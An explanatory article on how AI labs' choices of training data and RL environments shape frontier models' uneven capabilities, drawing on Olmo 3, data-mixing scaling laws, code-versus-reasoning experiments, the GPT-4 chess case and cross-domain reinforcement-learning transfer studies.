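# How AI labs' choice of training domains shapes what frontier models can do

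## How a lab decides what a model learns

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and, with further training, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The organizations that build these models, called labs, choose the text and exercises used in training. Their strongest current models, called frontier models, have uneven abilities. A model may write excellent code but struggle with something most people find easy. A model's capability profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across domains, which are subjects or types of task such as mathematics, coding, virology or cybersecurity.

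Labs also keep making models larger and training them for longer, which tends to improve performance in many domains at once. When a new model does better at chemistry, the cause may be its size or a decision to train on more chemistry. If performance in a domain depends mostly on what goes into training, a lab might make a model safer by leaving out a dangerous subject, and a forecaster might predict the next improvements from what labs are buying and building. If it depends mostly on size, neither approach would work well.

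Training runs in stages, and the lab chooses domains anew at each one. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to better predict each next token. It gains most of its knowledge and command of language at this stage. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a much smaller, more selective set of text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The lab first trains the model to imitate example answers, then trains it on tasks where a grader scores its attempts.

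Commercial labs publish little about what they put into each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its full recipes, including the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two of its models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both are small by frontier standards, and a large lab may use quite different proportions of each kind of data, but the paper shows at which points a lab chooses what to include.

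### Collecting text and setting the mixture

The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, badly formed pages and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, which gave the team 480 groups whose shares of the training data it could raise or lower. The English filter left the model little text from which to learn other languages, such as French, before the team set these shares.

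The data mixture is the share of each source in the text used to train the model. These shares may differ from those in the text the lab has collected. The table below groups the token counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for the collected text, pretraining and mid-training.

| Type of text | Share of text collected | Share of pretraining | Share of mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 27.4% |
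| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics, with papers in LaTeX | 0.6% | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Encyclopedias | 0.04% | 0.04% | – |
| Questions and answers | – | – | 13.9% |
| Instructions and worked reasoning | – | – | 14.4% |
| Total tokens | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion |

The team made about three passes over its code, turning 137 billion tokens into 409 billion, which raised code from 1.5 percent of the collection to 6.9 percent of pretraining. It made about four and a half passes over mathematical web pages.

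An automatic search set these shares. The team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and measured all of them on a set of tests. For each test, it fitted a formula that predicts the error from the mixture. The search then looked for the mixture with the lowest average predicted error across all tests, subject to a limit on how much the full run could repeat any source. The tokens drawn from a source could total at most somewhere between four and seven times the tokens available from it.

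The procedure's preference for mathematics or code comes entirely from its list of tests. When the team swapped in tests weighted toward question answering, mathematics or coding, the search returned mixtures that favored the corresponding domain. Optimizing for the average also left some tasks worse off. On trial models with a billion parameters, the optimized mixture of web topics lowered the average error but made results slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

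Llama 3 is an older and coarser example. Meta published its shares in 2024: about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. A change of a few points in such a list can involve a lot of text, because each point is 10 billion tokens for every trillion in the run. Apertus, another fully open model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. In a run of that length, shifting three points from general text to code adds 450 billion tokens of code, more than all the code in Olmo 3's pretraining. The same shift changes small categories the most. Taking two points from Llama 3's general knowledge would have removed 4 percent of that category's text, while taking them from the multilingual share would have removed a quarter.

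### Mid-training

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, defines mid-training as further training on a smaller, higher-quality data mixture aimed at particular skills such as mathematics and reasoning. The learning rate falls during this stage, so each batch of text changes the parameters less than the one before.

In Olmo 3, the stage uses 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the run. Mathematics and code together rise from about a tenth of the text to nearly two fifths, and language models wrote much of the material. For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 short trial runs and kept five. One of these sources directly targets MATH, a standard benchmark that comes with 7,500 practice problems. For each problem, the team generated 100 similar ones, with solutions in code and discussions in plain English. A trial run on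 this material raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 over mid-training, and its coding average rose from 19.8 to 31.9. Its average on reading and recall tests rose much less, from 68.5 to 71.3. Any decent text would have produced some of this improvement, because a falling learning rate improves a model by itself, so the team also ran the stage with deliberately unbalanced mixtures of the same length. Without mathematics, code and worked reasoning, the model scored 27.5 on mathematics and 11.9 on code, compared with 57.3 and 31.2 with the mixture the team chose. Replacing the questions, answers and instructions with more mathematics and code raised those scores slightly, to 60.8 and 35.6, but lowered the score on multiple-choice questions outside science from 77.4 to 69.6.

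Model size and token count were equal in these runs, so the differences in scores come from the mixture. Leaving out mathematics and code hurt performance in those domains more than it helped in the others, where scores stayed within about a point of the final mixture's. At this scale, a lab could therefore include mathematics and code, up to a point, with little loss elsewhere.

### Example answers and reinforcement learning

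Post-training begins by teaching a model to imitate example answers. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 2.25 million of them, of which 38 percent were mathematics and 30 percent were code. Chat and instruction following made up another fifth, and science, safety and other languages made up most of the rest.

The choice of training examples can greatly change how well a model performs in a domain. In one small trial, Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 examples of instructions with precise constraints to a base set of 100,000 examples. The score on a test of instruction following rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while a coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. The score on MMLU, an exam in 57 academic subjects, also rose, from 52.4 to 64.1, although the new examples were not lessons in those subjects. A higher test score therefore does not always mean that a model has improved in the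 domain the test is named after. In this case, the model may have become better at giving answers in the form the exam requires.

After a further round of training on pairs of better and worse answers, reinforcement learning begins. The lab supplies RL environments, which are sets of tasks with an automatic grader and any tools the model needs. The grader's score is called a verifiable reward when it comes from a mechanical check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, running code against unit tests, or checking whether a reply kept to its word limit. For each task the model writes several answers, the grader scores them, and an update makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the task, so the earlier stages must first train the model well enough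 to solve some of a domain's tasks. Ordinary conversation has no such check, so the Olmo team used another language model as a judge.

This stage can also be expensive. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors. At the team's assumed rate of $2 per processor-hour, this cost about $226,000, compared with $2.75 million for everything before it. The extra training raised the score on one test of instruction following from 47.6 to 68.1 and on a mathematics competition from 72.5 to 78.1. The MMLU score rose by one point, and the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by about one.

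### Why scale is hard to separate from choice

Scale refers to the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Compute is commonly approximated as six operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND* for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore took about 10^24 operations.

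A longer training run uses more text from every domain, even if each domain's share stays fixed. It also forces the shares to change, because good code and mathematics are limited and a lab can repeat them only so many times. Labs usually change model size, data and post-training together in each new generation. For most commercial models, outsiders can see the scores but not the parameter count, the token count or the data mixture.

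The open recipes let outsiders make a comparison they normally cannot. OLMo 2, the institute's previous generation, also had a 32-billion-parameter version, and its pretraining was longer, at 6.5 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 still scored higher on code (39.7 to 20.5) and mathematics (61.9 to 53.9), but lower on medical exam questions (53.8 to 62.2) and trivia (75.3 to 79.1). Ettinger and colleagues attribute the gains largely to their emphasis on science, mathematics and code, and they blame the same emphasis for slight losses in general knowledge. The architecture and filtering also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that emphasis. But Olmo 3 had less pretraining compute, so extra pretraining compute cannot explain why its coding score nearly doubled.

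### The chess case

The closest thing to a documented choice of this kind for a commercial model concerns chess. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper about whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, mentions in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves. OpenAI collected these games and filtered them for quality, including only those with players rated 1800 or higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. A rating of 1800 is the level of a strong club player.

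Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* that models peak where tasks are verifiable and where labs care enough to supply the data and environments (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). His example is chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy thinks the model improved far more than it otherwise would have because OpenAI added chess games to its training data, though some people took the improvement for general progress.

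That goes further than the OpenAI paper does. The appendix doesn't give the number of games, describe any data for GPT-3.5, or report a version of GPT-4 trained without chess. The newer generation was also not always the stronger player. In September 2023, Nicholas Carlini wrote in *Playing chess with large language models* that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a newly released OpenAI model, had ended the need to design a system specially for chess. People who tried it that week put it at around 1800 Elo and found it better at chess than GPT-4. OpenAI has not said which games the GPT-3.5 models had seen.

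A comparison between labs supports Karpathy somewhat better. In November 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) observed that no model from outside OpenAI had shown any talent for chess, and he attributed the difference to the chess games in GPT-4's training data. Other labs had large models by then, so if size alone produced chess skill, some of those models should have had it.

Experiments with small chess models show that both training data and model size matter. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports on two models trained only on game records. The smaller, with 25 million parameters, won 46 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which is rated roughly 1300. The larger, with 50 million parameters and the same training data, won 64 percent. Both were far smaller than GPT-3, OpenAI's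 general model of 2020, which had 175 billion parameters. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares models of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters trained on 10 million games. Each larger model played better, and the largest reached grandmaster strength in fast games against people.

A model needs very little scale to play competent chess once its training data includes the games, and more scale makes it play better. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of GPT-4's improvement came from the games and how much came from scale. The case also doesn't show whether the chess games made GPT-4 better at anything else, which is a harder question.

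### One ability or many

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay, argues that models do well on what they train on, tend to fail on what is new, and close gaps wherever data becomes available. It attributes early progress in coding to public repositories, which hold more than a billion recorded changes to software, and says mathematics followed once labs had gathered or generated enough data. Its claim that models show no notable generalization seems too strong. Adding worked reasoning and instructions to Olmo 3's mid-training, without lengthening it, improved scores on every group of tests, including reading and recall. Some of the added data consisted of questions and answers, however, so this is only suggestive evidence of generalization.

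Benchmark scores alone don't show whether a model improved because its general ability rose or because its lab worked harder on particular domains. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring unevenness by expressing each score in standard deviations from a human average and then taking the spread of the results. In its worked example, which uses just one mathematics test and one test of visual puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.38 against 0.49) and a smaller spread (0.91 against 1.50). A rise in general ability would produce that pattern, but so would a decision at Google to work harder on visual puzzles.

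Epoch AI, a research group, uses "deep" for a world in which one underlying ability improves performance in every domain, and "contingent" for a world in which a lab must train and pay for each domain separately. Evidence is needed to determine which description is correct.

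## Experiments that change the pretraining mixture

Olmo 3's mid-training trials kept model size and token count fixed and varied only the mixture. Other teams have applied the same design to pretraining.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, trained four models this way. Each had 7 billion parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens from the same seven sources: scientific papers, books, Wikipedia, code from GitHub, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and two large collections of web pages. One model used each source in proportion to its size, and another used equal shares. For the other two, the team used smaller trial runs to calculate one mixture meant to minimize average error across the seven sources and another meant to minimize error on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset outside those seven.

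| Mixture | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 25 | 51 | 43 | 71 | 79 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 46 | 40 | 70 | 78 |
| Lowest average error on the seven sources | 32 | 60 | 40 | 72 | 79 |
| Lowest error on OpenHermes | 37 | 67 | 40 | 72 | 79 |

The model with proportional shares did no better on the MMLU exam than blind guessing, which scores about 25. The best mixture scored 12 points higher with the same model size and number of tokens. Scores varied more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but three of the four models scored below the roughly 62 that answering "yes" every time would earn. The mixture hardly affected HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, or PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. The proportional model did best on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge.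 The team trained one model per mixture, so gaps of a point or two could be chance.

Together, the trial runs took about four times the compute of one 7-billion-parameter training run, although a lab could reuse the results for much larger models.

### A formula for help and harm

Researchers usually compare mixtures by the loss of the models trained on them. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 percent, and at 1.0, about 37 percent.

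Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, work first released in 2024, found that a short formula predicts the loss on each domain from the mixture, for a fixed model size and a fixed amount of training:

*L*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ exp(Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ *r*ⱼ)

Here *L*ᵢ is the loss on domain *i*, and *r*ⱼ is the share of domain *j* in the training text. The constant *c*ᵢ is the part of the loss that does not depend on the mixture, and *k*ᵢ scales the part that does. The coefficient *t*ᵢⱼ measures how training on domain *j* affects the loss on domain *i*, and a negative value means that more text from *j* lowers that loss.

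An example with invented numbers shows how the formula behaves. Suppose a lab trains only on code and prose, and that experiments have given these two equations:

- loss on code = 1.0 + 2.0 × exp(−3.0 × code share − 0.5 × prose share)
- loss on prose = 2.5 + 1.0 × exp(0.2 × code share − 1.0 × prose share)

With 25 percent code, the exponent in the first equation is −0.75 − 0.375 = −1.125. Its exponential is 0.325, so the loss on code is 1.0 + 2.0 × 0.325 = 1.65. The same method gives the other rows.

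| Code share (invented example) | Loss on code | Loss on prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.21 | 2.87 | 2.54 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 3.17 | 2.26 |
| 75% | 1.19 | 3.40 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 3.72 | 2.41 |

The returns from adding code diminish quickly. Raising code from 0 to 25% of the mixture lowers the loss on code by 0.56, while raising it from 75% to 100% lowers the loss by only 0.09. Training on prose also lowers the loss on code, with a coefficient of −0.5, so a model trained on no code reaches a loss of 2.21 on code instead of the 3.00 it would have if prose had no effect. Training on code raises the loss on prose, with a coefficient of +0.2, so a model trained only on code has a loss of 3.72 on prose, compared with 3.50 if code had no effect.

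The average loss is lowest at about 52 percent code. If the lab weighted prose three times as heavily as code, the best share of code would drop to about 22 percent.

Domain shares always add up to one, so a lab can add code only by removing something else. Adding the same number to every coefficient in one equation and rescaling *k*ᵢ to match leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the experiments determine only the differences between coefficients. "Harm" therefore means that a domain is less useful than the text it displaces.

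Ye and colleagues chose the formula by testing several candidates. They first trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of code and web text, then moved to 32 mixtures of code, books and web text. They fitted the candidate formulas to 24 of the 32 mixtures and checked the predictions on the other eight. The chosen formula's predictions of loss on code were off by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.88 for guessing the midpoint of the range.

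When the team fitted the formula to five broad groups of text, the loss for most groups depended mainly on the group's own share of the mixture. But dialogue helped with internet text, and code and mathematics problems conflicted with prose. At least for small models judged by loss, this suggests that a lab must train on each domain it wants to improve, rather than rely on any good text to improve everything.

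The formula also allows a rough comparison between choosing a better mixture and training for longer. The team used it to choose a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model matched the default mixture's final loss after 73 percent of the training steps. The default mixture would have needed an estimated 48 percent more steps to reach the model's final loss. The team measured that loss on the same collection of text it had tuned the mixture for, so the gain would probably have been smaller on other text.

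Two sensible mixtures can produce different strengths in models of the same size. *Chameleon* (2025) compares its own mixture with the one from Ye and colleagues on models of 684 million parameters, using perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The mixture from Ye and colleagues did better on scientific papers (7.55 against 8.31) and code (4.01 against 4.20), but worse on books (45.06 against 39.23) and both collections of web text. Ye and colleagues had optimized their mixture for a different collection, so these results are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

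Later work has revised the formula without overturning the basic finding. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that existing methods often set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately, which made the methods' results inconsistent. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes that domains share basic skills, differ in specialized ones, and compete for a model's limited capacity. Mixtures predicted from this theory gave lower perplexity than those from earlier laws, including Ye's and Shukor's, in all four of the paper's experimental settings.

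### When a small share teaches nothing

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found cases where a domain's first few percent of the mixture have no benefit, whereas the exponential formula implies that they help the most.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on a mixture of ordinary web text and biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model counted as knowing a fact if it completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with the exact answer. Because the people are fictional, the model could have learned the answers only from the biographies.

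Models with 70 million parameters trained on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies recalled almost none of them when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the text. Recall began to climb steadily only above 30 percent. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, recall stayed near zero up to a share of 30 percent, then jumped to 80 percent at a share of 40 percent. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same jump as the share rose. At a fixed share, recall also jumped with model size, from almost none of the biographies below a certain size to most of them in slightly larger models.

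Longer training did not compensate for too low a share of biographies in the mixture. With the share at 20 percent, the team extended the 70-million-parameter model's run to 512 billion tokens, enough to train on each biography about 3,000 times, but recall was still near zero.

A model trained on web text and biographies has limited capacity, and training allocates it wherever it lowers the overall loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with model size *M* as *A*/*M*^α, plus a constant. One more unit of capacity for web text then lowers that loss by α*A*/*M*^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. The benefit of using that unit for biographies depends on how often each fact appears in training. In a small model, every unit lowers the loss more when used for web text, so none goes to biographies. A larger model gains less from another unit for web text, so storing biographies becomes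 worthwhile. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is therefore proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies that appeared at varying frequencies. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in three families of published models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, where larger models had generally learned rarer facts. This evidence is weaker because the training data for those models is not public, and the Wikipedia page views used in its place only approximate how often each fact appears.

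The theory implies that discarding data can improve recall. With biographies held at a fixed share of the training mixture, the 410-million-parameter model's recall over the full set was near zero when it trained on all of them. Keeping a random quarter raised recall over the full set to 23.5 percent, because each remaining biography appeared four times as often. Keeping 56 percent raised it to 39.8 percent, but recall collapsed again when 62.5 percent were kept.

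Real domains are less uniform than a list of invented people. Biology text repeats some facts often and mentions others only once, so a model passes many small thresholds at different points, and the average across facts may look smooth. This would reconcile these results with the smooth curves that Ye and colleagues found for whole domains. Gu and colleagues found the same threshold pattern when they mixed in exercises on calculating the slope of a line between two points, so it isn't limited to trivia.

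These results make it harder to treat domain choice and scale as separate causes. Doubling a domain's share of the training data could have no effect on one model and a large effect on a slightly larger one. A larger model may also learn a rare subject that its lab never chose to emphasize.

### Does code teach reasoning?

Labs put a lot of code into pretraining partly because many researchers believe it improves reasoning in general. If so, including code would also change how well a model does on tasks far removed from programming.

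In the largest early test, from the company Cohere, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters (*To Code, or Not to Code?*, 2025, first circulated in August 2024). In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent of the tokens. They then tested the models' reasoning in ordinary language on 11 benchmarks, and their world knowledge on two sets of factual questions.

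Reasoning scores peaked at 25 percent code, 3.4 percent higher than with no code. These changes are relative, so a 3.4 percent gain on a score of 50 would be 1.7 points. Reasoning held up until about 75 percent code and was 18.3 percent lower with code alone. World knowledge scores fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4 percent at a quarter code and 31 percent at three quarters. Programming scores rose linearly with the share of code.

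In the paper's best-known result, a model trained first on an even mixture of code and text, and then mostly on text, beat a text-only model by 8.2 percent on reasoning and about 4 percent on world knowledge. The gain depends on this training order as well as on the presence of code.

In the same experiments, making that model six times larger, with the same number of training tokens, raised its reasoning score by 5.3 percent, less than the gain from code. Its world knowledge score rose to 2.7 times the earlier level, so for recalling facts, size mattered far more than training on code.

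Adding code to a pretraining mixture usually means removing text. To address this, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained two series of 374-million-parameter models. In one series, code replaced text within a fixed total of 132 billion tokens, and in the other, they added code to a fixed 132 billion tokens of text. They repeated each run with five random starting points.

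More code in the pretraining mixture improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into logical notation. When code replaced text, arithmetic peaked at 40 to 50 percent code. More code hurt performance on general knowledge, on understanding implied meaning and on turning active sentences into passive ones. This happened even when the amount of text was unchanged, so the loss of text can't fully explain the harm. Across a large suite of multiple-choice tasks, code widened the spread of results and raised the best ones, but the average change was not distinguishable from chance.

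The most serious challenge to the idea came from *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated two kinds of data that earlier studies had grouped together: pure code, meaning programs with the comments and explanations stripped out, and text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They removed only the pure code, replaced it with more of everything else, and trained new models from scratch.

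Including pure code greatly improved programming but lowered mathematics scores by 14.4 percent overall. The loss was concentrated in hard problems, with little effect on grade-school ones. Mathematics text improved competitive programming by up to 37 percent but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17 percent. Zhao and colleagues also increased the proportion of step-by-step material within a fixed amount of mathematics text, which improved scores on difficult mathematics and lowered programming scores by only about 1 percent.

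Aryabumi and colleagues' measurements may still be sound, because the two teams asked different questions. The models in the 2026 experiment trained on explained code whether or not they also had pure code. One of the earlier results also fits the newer account. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15 percent of a code-only mixture with notebooks, Stack Exchange threads and other code-related material, reasoning in ordinary language improved by 6.3 percent and programming scores fell by 9.4 percent. Models most likely learn to reason from text that works through a problem in steps, and some of that text happens to contain code. A lab that wants better reasoning should probably buy text with step-by-step explanations before buying more code.

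### Whether the mixture matters less in larger models

The published laws give different answers to this question. Shukor and colleagues propose one in which the effect of the mixture simply adds to the effects of model size *N* and training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + 1/(Σᵢ *C*ᵢ *r*ᵢ^γᵢ) + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The shares *r*ᵢ appear only in the second term, so the best mixture is the same at every model size. If one mixture's loss is 0.1 lower than another's at a billion parameters, it is also 0.1 lower at a hundred billion. That gap becomes more valuable with scale, because each further reduction of 0.1 from scaling up takes more compute than the last.

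The team fitted this law to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average error ranged from 0.3 percent on one web collection to 4.5 percent on Wikipedia. A second version of the law lets the mixture affect how fast loss falls as model size and training data grow, so the best mixture can change with scale. This version predicted loss more accurately on Wikipedia but slightly less accurately on several other text sources. For models that process both text and images, it predicted that larger models should train on a greater share of text.

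In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) instead multiply the effects of domain share and model size. Each domain contributes a term of the form *K*/(*s*^α *M*^β), where *s* is the domain's effective share and *M* is model size. Taken literally, the law implies that the gap in loss between two mixtures shrinks toward zero as models grow. In the team's tests, it fitted better than Ye's and Shukor's versions.

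Li and colleagues also investigated why the best mixture might change with model size. They trained small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and factual knowledge. Going from small to large lowered the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium for mathematics, and 4.3 times as much for knowledge. Extra size kept improving knowledge after much of the improvement in mathematics had already occurred, which agrees with the threshold results of Gu and colleagues.

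The training mixture keeps mattering across the model sizes that researchers have tried, and nobody has shown that its effect consistently grows or shrinks with size. Aryabumi and colleagues found that the trade-off between language tasks and programming grew as models went from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mid-training mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model also beat a hand-tuned one at 16 billion. *ProMix* (2026), which concerns robots rather than language, reports that a mixture found with a 15-million-parameter model gave gains of 7 to 11 percent over equal shares at every size up to 7 billion.

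Small experiments are an imperfect guide to which mixture is best for a large model. *Olmix* (2026) compared how tiny models and billion-parameter models rank the same mixtures, and found a rank correlation of about 0.9 for tiny models with 15 million parameters or more, and 0.73 for those with 1 million. When Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures at several model sizes, the largest set that kept the same order at every size contained only ten. A lab can therefore use small runs to avoid bad mixtures, but it should be less confident about using them to choose between good ones. For rare knowledge, small runs may be useless, because a small model can be below a threshold for learning it that the large model will cross.

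Scarce data adds another difficulty, because a short trial may use a small source once while the full run repeats it many times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that repeated text gives diminishing returns, though larger models benefit more from a limited supply. It also finds that a lab can repeat a scarce source far more often when it mixes in general text than when it uses the source alone. The law from Shukor and colleagues assumes no repetition, which is unrealistic for the small, high-quality sources that labs most want to reuse.

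All these models are small by frontier standards. The largest in the study by Li and colleagues has 55 billion parameters but uses only 1.2 billion for each token. Loss is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. In the four-model comparison by Shukor and colleagues, the mixture chosen for the lowest average loss on the training sources scored five points below the best one on MMLU. Li and colleagues accurately predicted scores on 14 benchmarks from loss, but they had to measure loss on more than 200 separate sets of text.

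Labs do not publish their frontier mixtures, so outsiders cannot check whether any of these laws hold for the models people use. Those models also go through extensive post-training, which most of these experiments leave out. Petty and colleagues note that they did not test how later training interacts with the share of code in pretraining, and this interaction could widen or erase the differences they found.

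## Experiments on how far reinforcement learning gains carry over

Some labs now spend heavily on post-training. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its reinforcement learning budget had passed 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. Each domain needs its own tasks and grader, so a lab covers only some domains at this stage. How much that choice matters depends on how far training in one domain improves performance in another, which is called transfer.

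### From graded attempts to higher scores

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm of the kind already described for Olmo 3: the model attempts a task several times, and an update favors the attempts that beat the group's average. The model picks each token partly at random, so its attempts differ. There are often 16 of them, and the grader typically gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt:

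*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *m*)/*s*

Here *R*ᵢ is the attempt's score, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of the attempt's tokens, and a cap limits how much one update can change that probability.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The grader checks only the result, so every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any wrong turns. Over thousands of tasks, the steps that usually lead to success are reinforced the most.

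A model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, so its progress depends on how often it already succeeds. A model that succeeds with probability *p* gets at least one success in 16 attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. That is 81 percent when *p* is 10 percent, 15 percent when *p* is 1 percent, and 1.6 percent when *p* is one in a thousand.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta-led study by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), Llama-3.1-8B initially had a success rate near zero in both WebShop, a simulated online store, and SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised its WebShop success rate to 34.4 percent, presumably because it occasionally found the right product. Its SciWorld success rate stayed near zero even after extensive training. The team then trained the model to imitate expert demonstrations, which raised its SciWorld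 success rate to 18 percent, and further reinforcement learning added 20 percentage points.

Labs choose training tasks partly by how often their model solves them. DeepSeek kept only the synthetic tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, excludes tasks that its model always or never solved.

### Six domains compared

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 automatically graded tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables.

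For the main experiment, the team drew 3,000 tasks from each of the six domains. They trained one copy of a model on each set and another on all 18,000 tasks, then tested every copy on all six. They did this with Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters that had not had any post-training.

Performance in mathematics, code and science improved substantially even when the training tasks came from another domain. Performance on logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved mainly with training in the same domain, although the 32-billion-parameter model showed modest transfer to tabular tasks. Training on the full mixture matched or beat training on a single domain, so the domains interfered little with one another. However, the mixture included all 3,000 tasks from each domain, so this result doesn't show that a lab can cover six domains with the number of tasks it would use for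 one.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all of Guru and compared it with three published models built from the same Qwen base, two trained on mathematics and one on science and mathematics. The table gives scores in the three domains where transfer was weak.

| Test | Domain | Guru trained on the same source? | Guru model | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
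| Zebra Puzzle | Logic | Yes | 39.4 | 0.1–1.0 |
| ARC-AGI | Logic | Yes | 3.3 | 0.0–0.8 |
| Code I/O | Simulation | Yes | 15.6 | 5.1–7.1 |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs | Simulation | No | 61.7 | 56.3–69.4 |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | Simulation | No | 71.3 | 56.5–65.9 |
| HiTab | Tabular | Yes | 74.2 | 50.4–54.4 |
| MultiHiertt | Tabular | Yes | 44.9 | 31.6–38.1 |
| FinQA | Tabular | No | 34.7 | 34.3–37.6 |

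Models trained on mathematics remained almost unable to solve Zebra Puzzles, which give a list of clues and ask who owns what. But the Guru model scored highest on only one of the three tests drawn from sources it had not trained on, so some of what looks like skill in a domain may be skill at one dataset's style of question.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science improve with training on other domains because pretraining already covered them well. They did not measure pretraining exposure, and the difficulty of the tests could also explain part of the pattern. Training on other domains improved results on easy mathematics and coding tests far more than on hard ones, and ARC-AGI and Code I/O were among the hardest tests in the set.

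The difficulty of the training tasks also affected transfer. Training on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a full range raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, from 82.3 to 73.1.

### Practice against imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined how mathematics training affects a model's other abilities. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. One learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and the other learned to imitate correct worked solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B.

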